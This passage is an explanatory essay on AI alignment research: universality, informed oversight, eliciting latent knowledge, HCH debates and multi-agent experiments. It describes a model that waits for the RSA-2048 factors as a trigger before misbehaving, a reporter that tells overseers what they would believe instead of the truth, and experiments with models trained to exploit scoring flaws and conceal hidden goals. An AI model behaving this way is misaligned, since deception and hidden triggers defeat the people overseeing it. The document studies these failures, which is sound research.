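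One might avoid the problem by having the model imitate actions the overseer would choose for itself. Christiano replied that this would probably sacrifice performance, and that the overseer would still need to know what the model knows to make sure it behaves well in new situations. Choosing for oneself also carries some risk. In an example from the same discussion, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries many defences, and one happens to disable the detector. If she reasons that this defence has gone well so far, she will use it more. Christiano accepts that an overseer can't do without such reasoning, since much of what anyone knows about good actions is that similar ones have worked before.

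### A model that waits for a factored number

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody had found when Christiano used it as an example. He imagines a model that behaves well until it sees the two primes and badly from then on. Nobody can show it the primes during training, so it earns full reward on every action. Some years after the model's release, someone factors the number, and the model starts behaving badly once it sees the primes.

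Universality during training doesn't prevent this. The overseer knows whatever the model knows at the time, but in Rohin Shah's explanation, the model can't really be said to know yet that it will deceive anyone. A generous ascription might still credit it with the belief "I will misbehave if I see the factors", since the rule is somewhere in the model. But even an overseer that knew about the rule would have no bad action to penalise, because its rewards apply to actions and every action in training is good.

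Adversarial training is a common way to look for rare failures. An adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model on those inputs. Here the adversary could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to produce such an input, because the only input that triggers the misbehavior contains the factors.

Christiano suggests letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. The adversary might propose "the model sees that someone has factored RSA-2048", and the overseer would work out from the model's internals what the model would do in that situation. Such a description is called a pseudo-input. The set of pseudo-inputs has to be wide enough to include every trigger, but a good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them. For example, no model could behave acceptably in "the situation in which the model kills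 everyone", so the adversary must not be allowed to propose it.

Another suggestion is to let the adversary make small changes to the model. If part of the network computes "if RSA-2048 is factored, misbehave", a small edit could turn it into "misbehave". But the same kind of edit might make a harmless model look dangerous if it contains a part for predicting what a hostile opponent would do. A model could also contain the rule in a form so scrambled that no small edit would reveal it, and checking whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general.

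Shah became more optimistic about this approach when he saw that the overseer, rather than people, would have to understand the model. The overseer's abilities can grow with the model's. He also hoped that situations in which a model deliberately works against its developers might form a natural category, which would be easier to recognise than a list of individual triggers. He called this an empirical question, and added that success in every case people had tried wouldn't rule out another case like RSA-2048.

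### From matching knowledge to asking for it

In 2020 Christiano described the underlying difficulty without using universality. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. People can check its predictions against what she says. The model may predict well because it represents what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts in the same way. Christiano called facts such as what Alice is thinking "inaccessible information".

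In his informal definition, a fact is accessible if people can check it using other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that supplies some accessible facts would also supply it. For instance, a model trained to predict the next day may also predict the next month correctly. All other facts are inaccessible. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restates the problem with a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' motion for many days ahead. They can check every forecast, but they don't learn about gravity from the forecasts.

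Christiano thought that people would care about inaccessible facts and would be at a disadvantage without them. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on a few easily measured numbers. Such a company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, so its code would become impossible to maintain, customers would lose patience and regulators would turn against it. People are at a greater disadvantage than a dangerous AI because they need to know one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, while the AI needs only some long-term goal that it can measure and that rewards gaining influence.

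He also wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own at every scale, because eventually a model would have some inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produced. When readers asked whether he was retreating from the hope that HCH is universal, he answered that the essay didn't reflect greater pessimism about iterated amplification, which he still considered the best concrete strategy available. He later explained that the essay was basically about the hard cases he had listed for universality a year and a half earlier, and was meant to clarify them. The opaque matrix in the universality post is one of those cases, since its track record supports the reported forecasts but leaves the other entries unchecked.

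Christiano changed his approach to the hard cases. In 2020 he said he would next look for ways to elicit inaccessible information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the resulting problem, usually called ELK, as training an AI to report what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and devices and is too complicated for people to operate. An AI operates it by searching over sequences of actions. For each sequence, a predictor uses a camera's recent footage to generate the video that the camera would show afterwards. The AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. Some sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the resulting video is equally reassuring.

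The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the footage from a tampered camera. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

Universality requires an overseer to reach the model's knowledge but lets it use any route it can find, and the tree of people may have to redo much of the model's work. In ELK, the predictor has already done that work and the reporter only has to translate the result. One can think of the reporter as a single belief ascription that developers would have to build and run, whereas Christiano's definition of universality uses ascriptions only as hypothetical standards. ELK also starts with questions that people can easily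 understand, such as where a diamond is, and sets aside concepts that have no human name.

### Two reporters with the same record

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what video the camera will show, then what a person watching it would believe. As long as people understand everything that happens, both reporters give the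 same answers. If the diamond is stolen but the video still shows it in place, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Any mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get 20 of them wrong in a predictable way. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but an honest reporter that gets everything right matches only 9,980.

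Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens formalized this worry as a theorem in June 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* represents an AI's environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others, with separate points for the AI's decision and its reward. Its example is a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must answer questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward depends on an evaluator's best guess rather than directly on whether the sun was shining.

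An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. A football referee who makes a wrong call because he trusted a linesman who is usually right is honest but not truthful. If an AI is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one, which is why rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

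The theorem concerns what happens outside training. In a version of the weather example with an invented rule, the evaluator sees only the temperature, and the AI sees all three measurements. In the training region, temperatures average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5, and the sun shines exactly on the days warmer than 15°C, about 16% of them. The evaluator calls those days sunny and is always right. The developers then use the AI in a hotter, hazier country, where the average is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4. About 89% of days there are warmer than 15°C, but the sun shines on only 40%, and an observer who also knows the rainfall and wind can tell which.

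An honest AI reports sunshine on 40% of days, while an AI that learned to give the evaluator's answer reports it on 89%, so the second AI is wrong on at least 49% of days. Both had perfect records in training and are equally good at working out the weather.

The proof follows the same pattern, comparing a rule that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is best under both rules, so an AI that pursues agreement everywhere performs optimally in training under either one. If the training method does not favour any of the AIs that perform equally well, it may produce this one. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

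The main theorem shows that training can't be certain to avoid a bad outcome if the method doesn't favour any AI over an equally successful one. It doesn't give the probability of that outcome. A method that judges AIs only by their behaviour in training can't favour one of the two weather reporters, because they behaved identically there and would get the same score. In practice, gradient descent finds some networks more easily than others, but nobody has shown that this favours honest ones.

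Economists' methods for rewarding honesty don't solve this problem for a trained AI, because they depend on a real reward. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer actually hands the object to the winner. Someone who asks a trained AI a question isn't offering it anything, so its honesty has to come from its training.

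The theorem also simplifies the developers' task by assuming that they and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. Nobody therefore needs a bridging hypothesis. If the AI instead represented a room as atoms, the developers would still face the same difficulty, and they would also have to work out which atoms make up Alice.

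### What access to internals changes

The two reporters give the same answers in training but compute them differently, so a method that examines the computation could in principle select the translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several such methods and found an argument against relying on each.

One idea is to prefer the simpler reporter, since the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. An example based on the Game of Life shows how this can fail. Suppose the predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and describe the world with rules such as "this kind of object moves diagonally". A reporter that translates must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. If an object of a million cells has no simpler structure, its description must be about that long. The human rule for how it moves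 stays short however many cells it contains, so with large enough objects the simulator is the simpler reporter. Penalising slow reporters fails similarly, because matching every cell can take longer than reasoning as a person would.

Another idea is to look for answers that don't fit together. Suppose plans that repeatedly access a certain part of the vault's memory corrupt the camera 49% of the time and really protect the diamond 1% of the time. The predictor has learned this. People can see that a plan accesses the memory but don't know that it matters, and they consider tampering and real protection equally likely explanations of a reassuring video. Since such a video appears about half the time, over many of these plans the simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases, a safe diamond in 25%, and both in only 0.5%. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6%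 of cases.

Someone who counted the answers could find it odd that successful protection and tampering almost never coincide. The translator would report 49% and 1%, with no such pattern. People can detect this difference without knowing what happened in any particular case. However, a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers until the totals looked natural, and training against the check would encourage it to do so.

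Experiments on real language models give some evidence of what a model's internals can reveal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal why. It also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

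The successful teams used tools including sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into components that people can often label. But searching the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much the teams' success depended on examining the network's internals.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of evidence more clearly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model wrote replies suited to a female user, for example, but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret with various tools. Tools that read internal activity helped, but in most of the tests the best technique was to supply the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without any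 access to internals.

A third experiment comes close to building ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in English. They then tested it on models that had received extra training, although it had not been trained on activity from such models. It recovered facts that the extra training had added, including biographical details that appeared nowhere in the text those models were reading. It outperformed earlier techniques on three of the four tasks that allowed a comparison.

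This is encouraging because the oracle answered kinds of questions it hadn't practised. But like the SmartVault's reporter, it learned from examples with known answers, so the same doubt applies to what it will do when nobody knows the answer. In all three experiments, the researchers had planted the secret and could describe it in a sentence, so they could tell when a method had succeeded, unlike an overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of knowledge.

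The informed-oversight argument also requires a more thorough tool for reading internals than monitoring a finished model does. Suppose a tool detects 99% of the ways a model could disable an alarm. If developers use it to monitor a finished model that had no reason to avoid it, they will probably catch the model disabling the alarm. If they use it to set the reward, the remaining 1% will still earn full reward, and training will tend to find them.

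## A universal tree given a world-altering task

Suppose a tree of people turns out to be universal, and someone asks it to end the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a well-known example of such a task in *AGI ruin a list of lethalities* (2022): burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train large AI models. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He pictures tiny machines that find and destroy the chips. To carry out such a plan, the tree would have to design something that nobody now knows how to build.

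### Choosing between two designs

Suppose A and C each propose a design, and A ranks its own higher. If A dominates C, an assessor who learns of A's ranking also expects A's design to do at least as well as C's, whatever else they learn about what A and C believe. This is the last step of the informed-oversight argument, applied to two designs instead of two actions.

For example, A might give its own design a 30% chance of working without serious harm and C's design 20%, while C gives its own design 60%. An assessor who hears all three numbers should also give C's design 20%. C may have simulated the machines in clean air, while A knows about both the simulation and the dust that would jam them. If A had rated C's design higher than its own, people could have used C's. Either way, the assessor expects to lose nothing by letting A choose.

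A's ranking also accounts for unwanted extras that C knows about. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it does only that and doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. If C included the transmitter for a purpose, a universal tree would know about it and rank the design lower.

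However, the argument only compares designs. A might give its own design a 2% chance of working and C's design a 1% chance. The assessor would trust those estimates too, so people would know not to rely on either design, but they would still have no way to do the task.

### What a universal tree may still lack

Universality requires A to know what comparable computations know, and there may be things that none of them knows. Suppose that in 1930 someone had asked a universal tree whether a lump of uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The answer depends on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. In 1930 physicists had not yet discovered the neutron, let alone seen uranium split. No comparable computation knew the number, so the tree could have answered "I don't know" and still been universal.

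More thinking would not have helped much, because the missing fact had to come from a laboratory. Christiano accepts this, and has written that amplification was never going to supply facts about the world without interacting with it, and that the aim is a good policy for handling data as it comes in. A universal tree could identify which experiment to do next, but people would still have to wait for the results. If a design needs forty rounds of trials and each lasts two months, the trials alone take nearly seven years.

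Finding a design is a separate problem from judging one. If someone points to a program C that knows a good design, the tree can recover it, because A must know whatever C knows, including the details of the design. But a person who asks for a design usually can't name a program that has one. There are about a trillion 40-bit programs, and being able to match any one of them isn't enough to identify the right one.

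One could let C be the whole search through those programs, since Christiano's definition allows C to be any process. A would then have to know whatever the search found, but A's budget would have to grow with the search. If trying each program takes an hour and k is 5, the budget comes to five trillion hours. *Towards formalizing universality* avoids this by assuming that its idealised systems have a perfect search, which nobody can build.

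The tree may also be slow. A ten-level tree with 1.1 billion days of work could finish in about ten days if everyone asked all their questions at once, but would take three million years if each question had to wait for the previous answer. An engineering problem lies somewhere in between because some of its choices, such as the motor and the weight of the frame, depend on each other.

Universality by itself puts no useful limit on k, which might be a million, or might grow with the size of the problem, as Wei Dai feared. In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky said that a scheme for building trustworthy AI could run something like 20 times slower than its rivals, but not a million times slower. Christiano thought a project with even a tenfold slowdown was almost certain to fail. A large k matters less if people use the tree only to check a small share of an AI's decisions, but the full slowdown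 applies if the tree has to produce the design itself.

### Whether the world needs a single great feat

These gaps matter most if someone must do something that no comparable computation knows how to do. Yudkowsky argues that someone must, because developers compete. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If the leader builds only a weak, harmless system, a less careful developer catches up. If all the large developers hold back together, they gain time, but progress in chips and algorithms lets smaller groups catch up. He concludes that while only a few developers have such systems, one of them must use its AI to stop the rest.

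He then argues that no weak system could do this. People have looked for a task that a passively safe AI could do and that would stop every other project, but nobody has named one. He expects none to exist because the other developers are about as capable as you are and don't want you to stop them, so you need an AI that can do things you weren't close to working out yourself. He regards any such AI as dangerous unless its builders have successfully designed it to be safe. He thinks using a language model to improve public debate would be pleasant but would not stop other developers.

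He adds that the AI can't learn such a task by practice, because people would notice the first failed attempt at burning all GPUs. The AI must therefore apply what it learned in safe training to a situation unlike any it has met. A universal overseer would help by knowing whatever the AI knew about the new situation, but it could not check a belief that neither of them had evidence for.

Failure to find a weak task is only moderate evidence that none exists, particularly since Yudkowsky rules out proposals by asking whether each could stop every rival on its own. Several partial measures might succeed together where each would fail alone. Christiano's view is closer to this. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he describes several ways things could go well. The problem may turn out not to exist, people may cope with it as it appears, researchers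 may solve it on paper in advance, or developers may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. He guesses that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, but warns that the number is made up.

Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing than he was to settle for an AI that does one thing, and that he cared more about aligned AI being competitive with other AI. His goal is to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in a position at least as good as the one people were in when they built them, so that those systems can deal with later problems themselves.

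Universality suits Christiano's goal much better than Yudkowsky's. If a developer's overseer knows everything that comparable AIs know, the developer can train a competitive AI without ruling out actions just because nobody can understand them. But knowing as much as five rivals do isn't enough to stop them. A universal tree might still help indirectly by giving people clear reasons, in English, not to run a particular AI. Christiano expects developers to be more cautious when the case for danger is strong, and he thinks it matters a lot whether the evidence would convince a broad group. Yudkowsky would answer that this only delays the last developer.

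### From algebra to a new algorithm

The two men had already disagreed in 2018 about whether a tree of people could do difficult technical work at all. As a test, Yudkowsky imagined copies of a person who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

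The method uses curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the network's error changes as the weights change. For a network with a million weights, a full table of curvatures would have a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation can instead estimate the curvature in one direction by comparing the slopes at two nearby points, so it never writes out the table. For the curve w³, the slope is 12 at w = 2 and 12.012003 at w = 2.001. The difference divided by 0.001 is 12.003, close to the true curvature of 12 at w = 2.

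A copy who knows only arithmetic could do that subtraction and division a million times without learning that the calculations train a network, or what the network is for. Yudkowsky chose this example because it lacks a good metaphor. People can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he doubted that any comparison would let someone without calculus use the whole method in a design.

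He feared that the copies would end up like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who speaks no Chinese but follows written rules so well that the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. The man can't use the room to order the dish he likes. By the same reasoning, the copies' good intentions can't influence a project that none of them understands.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, a system goes wrong because some process in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without creating one, and repeat. He also thought that people who each have only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face.

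He has also suggested how copies might together hold a theory too large for any one of them. One copy could be responsible for a condition A and another for a condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both". He argued that anything people can write down formally can be distributed this way, and that intuition mainly lets a person reach the same results faster than the formal steps would. This explains how a tree could store and use calculus. It's less clear what would lead the tree to calculus, among all the other formal systems its members could write down.

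Universality settles only part of this dispute. If some C knows Hessian-free optimisation and why it works, a tree that dominates C must know it too, so the limits of a one-day life have evidently not kept the tree from knowing it. But if the method is still undiscovered, a tree can be universal without discovering it. Christiano's belief that short-lived people will converge on good answers is a claim about invention, so it could be false even if universality is true.

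Yudkowsky illustrated the limits of convergence with two programs that play Go. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains a network to predict what the search will recommend, and searches again with the better network. The rules of Go determine who won, so the results of games can correct the training. The other program is a network whose moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. Someone trains a new network to jump straight to the state the original would reach after 100 steps, and repeats the process. The result can only approach the moves the original would eventually have settled on, and nothing outside the network shows whether those moves are right.

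Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as she likes, but he thought this would be good enough. That claim is easier to accept for mathematics, where a person can recognise a valid proof, than for a machine that has to work in the real world the first time.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that imitated the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference would have to be more capable than one that merely beat him. So an AI that could stand in for the people in the tree would already be dangerous, and its developers would need to trust it before the tree existed. Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either. He planned to use imitations that make plenty of mistakes but pursue no harmful goal, and to rely on an overseer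 that knows what they know. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that this kind of oversight was impossible.

### People as transistors

A simple way to make a tree of people as capable as any computer program is to have each person act as a transistor, as John Wentworth points out. In a version built from logic gates, each person receives two digits, each 0 or 1. They report 0 if both are 1, and otherwise report 1. Nine people can add one column of a binary sum, including the carry. With 288 people, the tree can add any two numbers up to about four billion, though nobody in it knows what the numbers are or even that the tree is adding.

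With enough people, the tree can run an advanced AI, and the AI can design the machines. Wentworth considers this entirely useless for alignment. Those who receive the design have no more reason to trust it than if the AI had run on an ordinary computer. Letting people in the tree break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help, since, as Yudkowsky notes, they can't tell whether a symbol serves a good or bad purpose.

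The transistor tree can compute anything, but it isn't universal. If someone asks it whether the design has a backdoor, it prints whatever the AI would have said. An assessor who suspects the AI of lying would not adopt that answer. Yet the AI's internal activity may contain the truth, and therefore so may the digits that the people pass to each other. A universal tree would have to find that truth and state it.

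By contrast, when Ana used a tree to choose between tram designs, each report was a sentence that its reader could weigh and question. A tree working on a hard engineering problem would probably combine both kinds of work. People might run a simulation mechanically and then discuss its results. The risk grows as more decisions move into the mechanical part.

A commenter replied to Wentworth that running an unexplained AI on a tree might be worth the risk if catastrophe were otherwise almost certain. That may be true, but the same argument applies to running the AI on a computer, so it gives no reason to use the tree.

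### Problems that people can't divide

Wentworth's main objection concerns trees that try to do better than this. In 2022 he wrote a deliberately one-sided attack on HCH, calling it the Infinite Bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing problems into parts. He accepts that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines. But to solve a large problem, the people in a tree must split every subproblem that needs splitting without missing anything crucial.

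This is a demanding standard. If a design involves 500 subproblems and each has an independent 1% chance of being one that can't be split, the chance that all of them can be split is less than 1%. The tree could sometimes avoid a bad subproblem by dividing the original problem another way, which would improve the odds, but someone would first have to notice that a division had gone wrong.

Another commenter drew on his own engineering work to explain why the divisions fail. In his experience, members of a team of ten have to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding largely overlaps. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with a chip might be realising that the customer never needed what was specified. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because nobody would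 understand enough to see such connections.

Rohin Shah was more hopeful about a tree than about a company, because a tree's members are copies with the same aim, so they have less office politics, and they all benefit from the same preparation. If it takes 100 hours to teach someone a good method for dividing work, a company of 1,000 people spends 100,000 hours on teaching, while developers who use copies of a single AI model spend 100. Wentworth found the point about shared preparation the most persuasive of Shah's, and said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it.

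Shah also noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth was not persuaded, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Another participant guessed from a handful of programming projects that a team's output rises with the square root of its size. He called this a crackpot model. It implies that 100 people do the work of ten, and that a thousandfold gain in output takes a million people.

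Wei Dai asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. One participant answered with an example from the early Covid pandemic. His housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed to estimate the risk of every outing and pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although they trusted one another to report honestly, the price saved a great deal of argument, because nobody had known how much an outing was worth to somebody else. This suggests that dividing work well takes information that goodwill doesn't provide. It also shows that people who want the same thing can invent an easy way to share that information.

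Wentworth was more hopeful about a simulated society of copies of himself, with small teams, discussion forums and bounties for solving problems. He thought they would probably do fine, and he would be much more optimistic if they could run experiments. His objection is therefore strongest against trees whose members each see one small question and cannot interact with the outside world.

If he is right about those trees, they aren't universal. Let C be one engineer who thinks about the laser, the chip and the algorithm together for a year and sees how to make them work. A tree that can't reach her conclusion within any feasible budget fails to dominate her. But a problem that neither she nor the tree can solve is not evidence about universality. A test of the definition would need problems that a single mind can solve, to see whether many short-lived minds can match it.

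### A relay of programmers

Ben Goldhaber led an experiment of roughly this kind from September to November 2018, with input from Ought, a research organisation that studied whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them into self-contained parts. The organisers recruited 103 programmers to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next, who had seen none of the earlier work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

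The players started 40 puzzles and solved four, in 48 hours of work. That success rate understates how well they did, because the work averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle, about what one person might have needed, and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five players. Their answer to one of the unsolved puzzles was wrong by only about one part in 100 million. The organisers hadn't made a rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

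The longest chain of players, 41 people who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle, failed because one line of their code wrongly excluded a starting digit. The error survived to the end because no one could both understand the program and search it in ten minutes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his whole turn reading it. He did best when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the puzzle.

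Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in relay. He expected short turns to be the main obstacle and would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. A relay also differs from HCH because the players work one after another on the same material and can't send questions to someone else. In 2019 Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, in which people split a task into a tree and each person sees only one part of it.

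### A million correct moves

Language models have since made much larger trials possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player must move the tower from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to a small language model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and had to return one move. The system discarded badly formed replies and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

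Suppose a model gets one move in 500 wrong. Without votes, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If an answer must lead by three votes to win, and mistakes are independent, a wrong answer wins about once in 124 million moves, even if all the wrong votes agree. The chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is then less than 1%. Voting can therefore keep small errors from building up in a very long chain of work, at least when each step has a right answer that most of the workers can find.

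This is strong evidence that the system is reliable, but very little evidence that it can invent anything. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the rule that solves the puzzle, so no call had to work out what to do or why. The system resembles Wentworth's transistor tree, although each of its parts does more than a transistor. Voting also requires answers that can be compared. If ten engineers propose ten different motors, each proposal has one vote, so voting can't identify the best one.

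In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a single AI agent with several kinds of team on less mechanical tasks. In financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than one agent. In a planning task where each step changed which steps were possible next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70%. These results fit the engineer's complaint fairly well, since splitting up the work did harm when each step depended on the last.

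A larger project shows how people can sometimes create that independence. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the AI model Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, and the finished compiler could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. The copies worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. But compiling the kernel was one large task, and all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

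Carlini got the copies making progress again by using GCC, an existing compiler. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compiled the rest, chosen at random, so that each copy could look for faults in different files. A compiler is demanding to build, and the copies wrote theirs with little supervision, but Carlini could divide the hardest part only because a working compiler already existed. For a machine that nobody has built, the tree would have no finished version to swap in, and would have to test the whole machine to find out which part was failing.
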